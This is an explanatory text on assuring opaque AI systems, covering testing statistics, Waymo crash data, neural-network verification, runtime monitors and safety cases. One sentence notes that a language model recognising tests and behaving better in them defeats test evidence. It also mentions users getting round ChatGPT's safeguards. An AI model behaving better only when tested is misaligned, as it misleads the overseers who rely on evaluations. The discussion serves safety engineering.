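Suppose testers put the network through n emergencies and it handles every one. If its true probability of failure on demand is p, and the emergencies are independent of one another, the chance of this perfect result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers don't want a network that only just reaches the limit to pass by luck more than 5 per cent of the time, so they need

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

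Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, this simplifies to

n ≈ 3/p.

For a limit of 1 in 100, 300 tests without a failure are enough, but for the reactor's limit of 1 in 10,000, the testers need about 30,000 emergencies without a failure. Likewise, a drug trial of 3,000 patients in which nobody dies of side effects supports only the claim that the drug kills fewer than 1 in 1,000, so London's comparison gives little help with much rarer failures.

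A test that allows the network one failure must be longer. The chance of at most one failure is (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, which drops to 5 per cent when n is about 4.74/p, or 47,000 emergencies. A test that allows two failures needs about 63,000. The testers should fix the length of the test and the number of failures allowed before they start. If they instead extended the test after each failure, a bad network would have more than a 5 per cent chance of passing.

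A good network can also fail the test. A network that misses 1 emergency in 100,000 is ten times better than the limit, but it still has about a 26 per cent chance of missing at least one of 30,000 test emergencies. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing must therefore build a network far more reliable than the plant requires.

With one real emergency a month, the plant would take 2,500 years to collect 30,000. A simulator could produce that many quickly, but the result would be only as good as the simulated emergencies.

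### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators expect failures that could destroy an airliner to occur less than about once per billion flight hours. The zero-failure rule then requires 3 billion hours of operation, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 34 years, but only if no copy failed and the software did not change during that time.

NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in 1993 that this makes it infeasible to measure the reliability of life-critical software by testing. They also considered a popular workaround, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the versions check one another. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, well within the limit. But if one in a thousand of the first version's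 failures also affects the second, they will fail together once in 100 million hours, ten times too often. Ruling out such a small overlap would take about as much testing as the workaround was meant to avoid.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year with a Bayesian argument, one that starts from a prior belief and updates it as evidence comes in. Suppose someone begins with no idea of a program's failure rate, treats every rate as equally plausible, and then watches it run for t hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is

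t / (t + s).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000 and about a 1 in 11 chance of surviving the next 10,000. A clean record therefore supports confidence for a period shorter than the record. Some systems required more reliability than testers could show, and Littlewood and Strigini thought that other evidence available at the time, such as the quality of the development process, could not make up the difference.

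Nobody can establish in advance, by testing alone, that a program has a failure rate of one in a billion hours. A program may well be that reliable, though, and airliners have good safety records.

### Using evidence from before the test

Testers usually have some idea of how good a system is before they test it. They may know how an earlier version performed, how the developers built the new one and how it did in simulation. Conservative Bayesian inference lets testers use such evidence without claiming more than they know. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate, and the answer can depend heavily on details that nobody can defend. In the conservative version, testers make only one or two statements about the failure rate, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic prior that fits them.

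Suppose the plant's assessors are 90 per cent confident, before any formal test, that the network misses no more than 1 emergency in 100,000. Write θ for this confidence, ε for 1 in 100,000 and b for the plant's limit of 1 in 10,000. The most pessimistic prior consistent with this statement puts the 90 per cent exactly at ε, the worst rate it allows. It puts the other 10 per cent just above b, where the network is unacceptable but as hard as possible to tell from an acceptable one. After n emergencies without a failure, the confidence that the network meets the limit is at least

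θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

This reaches 95 per cent when n is about 8,300, little more than a quarter of the 30,000 tests that the zero-failure rule requires. If the assessors start with 80 per cent confidence, they need about 17,000 tests. If they start with 50 per cent, they need about 33,000, so the prior evidence does not reduce the number of tests.

Most of the reduction in testing depends on how the assessors came to be 90 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. Reaching that confidence by testing alone would take about 230,000 tests without a failure, so they would need some other strong evidence, and it is hard to see what would support such a figure for an opaque network. A good record for an earlier version would help only if they could show that the new version is at least as good.

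The method is also fragile, because the assessors lose all their confidence if the network fails once. The most pessimistic prior then puts the 90 per cent at a failure rate of zero, which the failure has ruled out. The assessors can prevent this by also stating a lowest plausible failure rate, but they then have to defend a second number. Like the zero-failure rule, the method assumes that the tests are independent, that they represent real emergencies and that p stays the same throughout.

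### The driving record

Driverless cars provide the largest public test of these ideas. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Under the zero-failure rule, showing that driverless cars are no worse than human drivers would therefore take 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars' own death rate was close to the human one, estimating it to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before they went into use.

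Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The table gives the three main outcomes, with approximate counts calculated from Waymo's percentages.

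| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

Chance cannot explain differences this large. Even the count of 3 is consistent with a long-run average of at most about 9 over the same distance, still about 85 per cent below the human figure. Results vary more by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes. For head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, the counts were 9 for Waymo and 13 for human drivers, too few to show a difference.

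The results for single cities show that a perfect score can mislead when the distance driven is short. Waymo had no crashes causing serious injury or death in Los Angeles or Atlanta, and reports a 100 per cent reduction for both. In Los Angeles, where it drove 67 million miles, the zero-failure rule puts its rate below about 0.045 per million miles, compared with 0.15 for human drivers. In Atlanta, where it drove only 8.6 million miles, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.35, which is above the human rate of 0.22. Human drivers would have had about a 15 per cent chance of having no such crashes over the same distance.

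The choice of comparison group matters too. The human drivers include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so beating them does not show that Waymo is safer than a careful driver. They also drive older cars on average. To address the difference in car age, Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which found 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers of recent models, and 92 per cent fewer than for human drivers overall. Another adjustment allows for the 32 per cent of human injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without it, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent.

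Outside researchers have found a smaller but still large difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied roughly 50 million miles and counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68 per cent reduction. The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. The institute is separate from Waymo, although Waymo quotes the institute's chief research officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners".

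Waymo says it still has not driven far enough to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes, and it does not report them separately. Its total mileage is very close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but that figure applies only if there are no deaths. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over Waymo's distance. Even if Waymo's true rate were 80 per cent lower, it would have about a 45 per cent chance of at least one death, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo also advises against using national averages, because crash rates vary so much between places.

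In September 2026, Waymo called its safety data "unequivocal". That is close to true for injuries on the streets where it operates, but a claim about deaths has to rest on other evidence. Serious injuries and deaths often have the same causes, so a large fall in one makes a fall in the other likely. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its system replacing one of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. A conservative Bayesian calculation could use this kind of result as prior evidence, though Waymo chose and ran the simulations itself.

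Most of the evidence that justifies Waymo's cars comes from driving them on public roads. Waymo defends early deployment with a RAND model in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting for much better ones. But the model assumes the cars are already slightly safer, which nobody could have known from their driving record before the first few million miles.

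### What breaks the inference

The zero-failure rule assumes that the tests resemble the situations the system will face. Suppose that in 1 of every 1,000 real emergencies at the reactor a temperature sensor is stuck, and that the network misses half of these emergencies. Those misses alone give it a failure rate of 1 in 2,000, five times the plant's limit. If the simulator never produces a stuck sensor, the network could pass 30,000 tests, or 30 million, without revealing the fault. A language model that recognises tests and behaves better in them creates the same problem, even when the tests are realistic.

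Conditions also change after the test. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that has learned to diagnose more serious cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. The factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm keeps giving the more serious diagnosis. Patients then have operations they don't need, and hardly anyone notices, because a tumour removed unnecessarily looks like a successful treatment. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials would reveal this, not the reliability indicators. They may be too pessimistic about the indicators, since Durán and Jongsma could add regular trials to the list.

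A system may also be less reliable in a new place. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and at a hospital in Copenhagen. According to Quartz (2026), Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance. The cities in Waymo's safety data get no appreciable snow, but in July 2026 the company was preparing to run cars without drivers in Denver, where it snows. Its 271 million miles are good evidence of reliability on dry streets in Phoenix but much weaker evidence of reliability on icy streets in Denver.

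Knowing how a system works can help predict where its track record will stop applying. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity matters in medicine partly because it can make it harder to ensure that a model generalises. Anyone who had seen that the cancer algorithm relied on postcodes would have known to check it when the factory closed. Explanations and track records can therefore support each other, though neither can replace the other.

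Software updates raise the same question about each new version. Véliz and colleagues point out that aspirin works the same way from year to year, while many algorithms change as they receive new information. On a strict reading, a plant that retrains its network after 20,000 successful tests has to start again from zero, because p may have changed. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases. It argues that researchers often group versions of a safety technology, that recent miles make up a growing share of the total, and that smaller groups would weaken the statistics. Pooling is a fair way to measure the effect of the whole programme, but a passenger rides with the current version, which may be more or less safe than earlier ones. Waymo drove around 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. If one release had covered all of them, the company could have checked it for serious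 injuries, since human drivers would have had about 10 such crashes over that distance, but not for deaths, since only about half a death would be expected at the human rate.

Finally, failures may be correlated. If the testers build 30,000 emergencies by making 100 slight variations on each of 300 originals, the network may handle all 100 variations of an original or miss them all. In that case they have in effect run only 300 tests, and a perfect score shows only that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. Running more copies of the same software doesn't help either if a rare condition makes every copy fail at once. The reactor's simulator can also introduce correlation. If its equations describe a runaway reaction wrongly, all 30,000 successes depend on the same mistake, as would any further successes in that simulator.

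## Mathematical proof and runtime limits

No matter how many emergencies the plant simulates, it tests only a sample of the readings the reactor could produce. Formal verification proves mathematically that a system meets a written specification for every input in a stated range, so engineers don't need to estimate a failure rate within that range. The hard parts are writing a specification worth proving and finding a proof for a network large enough to be useful. If engineers can't find a proof, they can add a runtime monitor, a simpler device that checks the network during operation and takes over when the reactor reaches a limit.

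### Proving a property of a small network

Suppose a tiny version of the reactor's network has two inputs, both scaled from 0 to 1: the temperature, x1, and the coolant flow, x2. Like many modern networks, it uses the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. It calculates

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = 2h1 − h2

and shuts the reactor down when y exceeds 0.4. Engineers want to prove that it always does this when the reactor is hot and poorly cooled.

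1. Write the specification. Here it is y > 0.4.
2. State the input range. The engineers choose temperatures from 0.6 to 0.8 and coolant flows from 0.1 to 0.3.
3. Calculate bounds. Over this range x1 − x2 lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and so does h1. The sum x1 + x2 − 1 lies between −0.3 and 0.1, so h2 lies between 0 and 0.1. The output y therefore lies between 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.7 − 0 = 1.4.
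4. Compare the bounds with the specification. The lowest possible output is 0.5, so the network shuts the reactor down for every input in the range.

These four lines of arithmetic cover infinitely many inputs, but the bounds are pessimistic. The 0.5 combines the smallest h1 with the largest h2, and no single input produces both. If the shutdown threshold were 0.55, these bounds would be inconclusive.

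A verifier can then split the problem into two cases. If h2 is zero, y equals 2(x1 − x2), which is at least 0.6. If h2 is positive, y equals x1 − 3x2 + 1, which is at least 0.8 when x1 + x2 is at least 1 and x2 is at most 0.3. Both figures are above 0.55, so the proof succeeds. With a threshold of 0.65, the verifier would instead find a counterexample, showing the engineers which readings cause the failure. At a temperature of 0.6 and a flow of 0.3, y is 0.6 and the reactor keeps running.

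Each split doubles the number of cases. A network with 300 undecided ReLUs could need 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In the example, h1 did not need splitting because x1 − x2 stayed positive. A narrower input range leaves fewer ReLUs undecided, so the difficulty depends on both the input range and the size of the network.

The proof covers the sensor readings, not the reactor's actual state. Suppose the true temperature is 0.7 and the flow is 0.2, but the thermometer is stuck at 0.3. The network calculates y = 0.2 and keeps the reactor running. The proof is still valid because 0.3 is outside the range of readings it covers.

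### From aircraft to current tools

The best-known early proofs concerned a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified properties of the system's 45 neural networks, each with 300 ReLUs. The networks used the speeds and courses of two aircraft to advise whether to turn. They proved, for example, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away, and never "clear of conflict" when it is close and on a collision course. Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with only 10 to 20 ReLUs.

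Katz and colleagues also showed that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so every known method can take impossibly long on some cases. Their algorithm still worked because it could ignore many of the ReLUs. They did not prove that two aircraft will never collide, because that also depends on how the aircraft move, whether they follow the advice and whether the sensors are accurate.

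An annual competition tests the current tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 tools competed on 30 sets. The winning tool in 2026 solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, which its developers built in two months with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, solved 3,108.

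The competitors vote on which problems go into the main track, so even a score of 94 per cent does not show how the tools would do on a network from a real plant. The networks also vary greatly.

| Task | Parameters (mostly weights) | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a controlled system stable | 275 | 6 |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| Classifying malware | 102,000 to 1.5 million | 4,000 |
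| Classifying small images | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| Classifying large images | 138 million | 150,000 |

For image networks, the usual property is local robustness, meaning that the label stays the same when no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount. In one set of problems, the limit for some networks is 1 part in 255. Local robustness matters because some networks change their answer after alterations that nobody can see. It doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, since a network that labelled every picture "empty road" would be perfectly robust.

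The competition includes properties closer to what the plant needs, such as a controller keeping a system stable, but mainly for much smaller networks. The reactor's network has perhaps one or two dozen inputs, so if it is also small, engineers could probably prove some useful properties of it with today's tools.

Language models are far beyond the reach of current proof methods. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) gives part of the reason, showing that a verifier that sees only inputs and outputs may have to try every possible text. A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten fragments. Proofs that use a model's internal structure cover only parts of the model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives bounds for the first two attention layers of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. Attention layers pass information between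 words.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied verification to the sparse autoencoders that researchers use to label a model's internal features. They found that swapping a word for a synonym can change which features are strongest, and therefore the interpretation. Retraining one autoencoder with verification in mind cut its maximum proven error by about 90 per cent. Even then, only 2 or 3 of its 20 strongest features were guaranteed to survive such word swaps, partly because GPT-2 itself is fragile. They write that verifiers do not yet scale to the full model.

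Verifiers can be wrong. The tool in fourth place in 2026 had 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, compared with one for the winner. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they catch a false proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a result very close to the threshold may change with the software that runs the network. The plant could allow for this by proving that y is above 0.41 instead of 0.4.

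### Proofs about ordinary software

Proving properties of ordinary software has recently become much easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs total 180 million lines.

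Programmers had been testing these libraries by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of partly random inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs. They guarantee that each program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, rather than just a sample, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux, so a fault in a real chip could still cause a crash.

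People don't have to read 180 million lines of proof to trust them. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small, verified program can check each proof and reject any that is invalid, so it doesn't matter if the AI writes nonsense along the way. Users of network verifiers, however, mostly have to trust the tool. Ladner and colleagues hope that future competitions will require proofs that a separate program can check.

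This success doesn't carry over to learned models, mainly because "no crash" is so easy to specify. It means the same thing for a photo viewer and a spreadsheet reader. Engineers could prove that the program running the reactor's network won't crash, since it only multiplies and adds numbers in a fixed order. But that proof would hold even if the network's weights were random, so it would be no evidence that the network shuts the reactor down when it should.

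To prove that, the engineers would have to specify which combinations of readings are dangerous. If they could list all of them, they would hardly need a network, as in Robbins's Catch-22. The aircraft proofs suggest that engineers could partly avoid this problem by specifying the clear cases and leaving the unclear ones to the network. But the proof wouldn't cover the unclear cases, which are the reason for having a network.

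Ordinary code is also easier to reason about. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that a learned component's behaviour is determined by data rather than by instructions, as in ordinary code. A programmer who writes a loop usually knows why it stops before the end of a list, and a proof can follow that reasoning. No one chose a network's individual weights for a reason, so a verifier has to work out bounds for the whole calculation.

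A programmer can fix a bug that makes a proof about a library fail by correcting the faulty lines, but developers usually have to retrain a network when a verifier finds a counterexample. Retraining may change the network's behaviour elsewhere and invalidate earlier proofs. The plant may therefore get more from easily produced software proofs by using them on the ordinary code around the network, including the code of a runtime monitor.

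### How a runtime monitor works

The classic design for a runtime monitor is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. Its four parts would work as follows at the reactor.

1. The complex controller. The network runs the reactor as long as everything is normal.
2. The monitor. A separate device reads the temperature and pressure every second and calculates whether a shutdown would still work if it waited another second.
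3. The switching rule. If waiting might make a shutdown too late, or if a reading is missing, the monitor takes control away from the network.
4. The simple safe controller. It closes the feed valve and opens the cooling fully. The network cannot countermand it, and only a person can restart the reactor.

A short proof justifies this design. A state of the reactor is recoverable if the simple controller, starting from it, can keep the reactor out of danger. The monitor lets the network keep control for another second only if every state the reactor could reach in that second is recoverable. A reactor that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in one, whatever the network does. Engineers have to understand the reactor, the monitor and the simple controller, but not the network.

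A geofence is a boundary that an unmanned aircraft must not cross. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses it as an example of a limit that conventional equipment can enforce. An ordinary navigation system can locate the aircraft, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back, even if the AI that flies it is completely opaque.

A monitor also reduces the amount of testing that the network needs. Suppose limits on temperature and pressure catch 95 per cent of the reactor's emergencies in time, and the monitor almost never fails on these. The network has to catch only the other 5 per cent, such as a slow build-up of unreacted chemicals that no single reading reveals. It could miss 1 in 500 of those and the plant would still meet its limit, since 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.0001. Under the zero-failure rule, testers would need to test the network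 on about 1,500 such emergencies without a failure, compared with 30,000 emergencies for a network working alone.

### Where monitors fail

A monitor that switches too late is useless, and the right moment depends on physics that engineers may not know exactly. Suppose the reactor becomes uncontrollable above 200°C and heats by at most 2°C a second. It takes 10 seconds after a reading for the coolant to start working, and the temperature then climbs another 10°C before it falls. The monitor must switch at

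200 − (2 × 10) − 10 = 170°C.

If the engineers set the limit at 190°C to avoid needless shutdowns, the reactor could reach 220°C. Even the limit of 170°C fails if an impurity makes the reactor heat at 5°C a second, because the temperature could then reach 230°C. Allowing for this faster heating would require a limit of 140°C, which is unworkable if the plant normally runs at 150°C.

Faulty sensors can defeat a monitor even if its designers chose the limit well. A monitor that shared the network's stuck thermometer would miss the same emergencies as the network, 1 in every 2,000. If the monitor had its own thermometer and missed only 1 in 100 of those emergencies, both would miss 1 in 200,000 overall. But they could fail together more often than that, because the same sticky residue might coat both thermometers.

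The reactor's monitor can use a thermometer, but a monitor for a driverless car has to locate pedestrians, which usually takes machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle in Arizona in 2018. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle. Its laser sensor then switched between "vehicle" and "other", and later between "bicycle" and "unknown". Because the classification kept changing, the car never determined where she was going. A monitor with perfect rules for avoiding pedestrians would have been little help if it had relied on the same faulty perception.

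Designers can give the monitor its own, simpler picture of the surroundings, as in automatic emergency braking, but this covers only some of the dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which such systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions and not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. If the monitor brakes too readily, the main system also has to avoid safe manoeuvres that would set off the brakes.

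Finally, there may be no safe action to switch to. A train can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot, and a car that brakes hard on a motorway may cause a crash. In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her under a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi then began to pull over, normally a safe response to a collision, and dragged her along the road. Shutting down a nuclear reactor may not make it safe either. At Fukushima in 2011, the reactors that were running shut down after the earthquake as designed, but the fuel kept producing heat and the tsunami disabled the cooling.

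### Guaranteed Safe AI

Each of these failures involves a gap between the real world and the engineers' description of it. The most ambitious proposal for using proof in AI safety would tackle this by making the description part of the guarantee. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a Guaranteed Safe AI system as one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee based on three components:

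- A world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, including what is uncertain about them.
- A safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. Ideally, society would decide this collectively.
- A verifier, which shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The result could be a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

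The world model for the reactor would be a set of equations for heat, pressure and chemical reactions, with a range for each uncertain quantity. The specification might be that the temperature exceeds 200°C less than once in 10,000 years. The verifier would have to show that the network, valves and cooling together meet this specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot provide this kind of assurance for powerful AI. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade.

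Critics doubt that anyone can make the specification and the world model good enough. Bloomfield and Rushby call the proposal "speculative" because they think nobody currently understands AI well enough to show that it is free of faults. They also say that stating the assumptions about a system's surroundings is often the hardest and most error-prone part of engineering it. In many major accidents, they argue, parts that met their own requirements interacted in unexpected ways. Their examples include Chernobyl and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. A proof that each part met its specification would not have prevented such interactions.

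Machine learning could help build the world model, but the model may then have errors that are hard to detect. Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Models Are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) that engineers cannot assure the accuracy of a model built this way. The guarantee would then rest on a second opaque system. Durán and Jongsma raise a similar objection to explaining one program with another.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm and causation are hard to define formally. They suggest using several specifications or world models at once, and making the models conservative so that they include more possibilities than are likely to occur. In the reactor example, this would mean assuming that the reactor can heat up by 5°C a second even if nobody has seen it exceed 2°C a second. This would cause more needless shutdowns, and the method covers only the uncertainties that somebody has thought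 of.

The strength of the criticism depends on the system. Chemical engineers have good equations for reactors, and the harm they want to prevent is a physical event they can describe. A general-purpose language model can affect the world through anything people do with its answers, and nobody has a mathematical model of that. The software proofs of October 2026 show that AI can write proofs on a huge scale. This makes the proposed verifier more plausible, but the specification and the world model remain about as hard to produce as they were in 2024.

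### Minimising trust in the AI

Bloomfield and Rushby take what they call the dependability perspective and would give up on proving that the AI is safe, trust it as little as possible, and guard it with simpler components that engineers can understand. They contrast this with the trustworthiness perspective, which relies on training, testing and internal safeguards to make the AI itself reliable. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they argue that attention has shifted from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI" and should shift back.

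Engineers used similar methods long before modern AI to put commercial software of unknown quality into critical systems. In its pure form, the safety argument does not rely on the AI, so the monitor would have to meet the plant's limit of 1 in 10,000 alone. It could do so only if simple limits caught nearly every emergency in time. If 5 per cent of emergencies are visible only to the network, the plant has to rely on the network to some extent and find evidence to justify doing so. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that most systems will fall between the two perspectives.

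Guards can also be layered. A driverless car might have a monitor that uses machine learning to perceive the road, backed by a simpler one that uses only conventional software. The more capable monitor could act early and gently, leaving hard braking to the simpler one. Designers can sometimes avoid the problem altogether by changing the task. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running a driverless shuttle bus on its own isolated track, where it would not need sophisticated AI to recognise other traffic.

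Monitors can also provide early warnings. If a car must not hit pedestrians, its designers might also require it to stay a metre away from them and count how often it comes closer. If one car often comes too close, it may have a dirty sensor, but if the whole fleet does, that suggests a fault in the design. The reactor's operators could count how often the monitor steps in before the network has acted. Real emergencies happen only once a month at the reactor, so these near misses might reveal a problem with the network years before an accident would.

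The dependability perspective helps the plant more than proving properties of the network does, because the danger shows up in temperatures and pressures that a simple device can measure, and the reactor usually has a safe state to go to. This approach is much harder to apply to a language model that advises doctors, because a monitor would have to recognise bad medical advice, which takes about as much knowledge as giving good advice.

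## Safety cases

The plant now has simulated emergencies that the network handled, proofs about some of its outputs, and a monitor that can overrule it. None of these alone justifies relying on the network. A safety case combines such evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. Engineers now also write them for military aircraft, cars, medical systems and high-rise buildings.

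### The parts of a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu et al., 2026) describes three building blocks of a safety case. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes a fact. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Engineers usually draw the case as a tree, with one top claim, subclaims beneath it and evidence at the bottom. The reactor's tree might look like this.

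- Top claim: the network and monitor together fail to stop the reactor in no more than 1 in 10,000 real emergencies.
- Context: this reactor, with its present catalyst and sensors and the current version of the network.
- Monitor claim: the monitor stops the reactor in time in at least 95 per cent of emergencies. The evidence is the calculation of how fast the reactor heats up, plus trials of the monitor's thermometer and valves.
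- Network claim: the network misses no more than 1 in 500 of the other emergencies. This depends on three smaller claims.
  - Test claim: the network misses no more than 1 in 500 simulated emergencies of this kind. The evidence is 1,500 tests without a failure.
  - Noise claim: ordinary sensor error does not cancel a shutdown. The evidence is a proven bound, which keeps the network's output above the shutdown threshold for all readings within the sensors' margin of error around each tested emergency.
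  - Transfer claim: the network does as well in the real reactor as in the simulator. The evidence is an explanation study, which found that the network relies on temperature, pressure and flow and found no sign that it relies on quirks of the simulator.

The top claim follows by arithmetic, since 5 per cent of 1 in 500 is 1 in 10,000. The network claim follows from the three smaller claims only if they cover every way the network could fail. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, call this condition a side claim, and it needs its own evidence.

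The explanation study only has to look for a reason to distrust the simulator results, not justify any particular decision. The transfer claim is still the weakest part of the tree, because a network can use the right readings but combine them in a way that works only in simulation.

A defeater is a reason that, if true, would undermine a step in the case. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two kinds. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak for the claim, though the claim may still be true. For example, the testers may have run the 1,500 emergencies on last year's version of the network. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a plant log of a real emergency that the network ignored. The engineers must show that each defeater is mistaken, change the plant or the argument to remove it, or record it as a doubt they have decided to accept.

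### How doubt adds up

Suppose the assessors are 95 per cent confident in each of the test, noise and transfer claims. The network claim needs all three. The chance that at least one is false cannot be more than the sum of the three doubts, so

confidence in all three ≥ 1 − (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.85.

If a safety case depends on three claims, each held with 95 per cent confidence, assessors can be sure of only 85 per cent confidence that all three are true. If the claims are independent, the figure is 0.95³, or about 86 per cent. If a single mistake would make all three false, it could be as high as 95 per cent. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, list independence among the assumptions behind the 85 per cent lower bound, but only the multiplication requires it, and the bound holds however the claims are related.

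The monitor claim and the side claim are also necessary. If the assessors are 95 per cent confident in each of those too, their guaranteed confidence in the top claim drops to 75 per cent.

That matters a great deal for safety. Suppose the plant misses 1 emergency in 10,000 if the top claim is true but 1 in 100 if it is false. With 75 per cent confidence, the overall chance of missing an emergency is

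0.75 × 0.0001 + 0.25 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0026,

which is 26 times the limit. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Extra tests would do little to reduce it if the assessors' main worry is the simulator.

A second argument for the same claim can help, but it adds little if it shares the first one's flaws.

### AMLAS

The tree above does not show how the plant's engineers should collect the evidence while they build the network. The University of York's method for this is Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages.

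1. Scoping. Engineers decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the learned component must meet. A monitor or a human fallback can reduce its share.
2. Requirements. They turn these into something measurable. "Identify pedestrians near the crossing" might become a rule that the box the software draws around a pedestrian is at most 10 per cent too large in any dimension.
3. Data management. They specify what the data must cover, then collect and check it.
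4. Model learning. They train the model, test it and record the choices they made.
5. Verification. People sufficiently independent of the developers check every requirement by testing, formal proof or both, using data the developers have not seen.
6. Deployment. Engineers connect the model to the rest of the system, test the combination and plan for the errors they expect.

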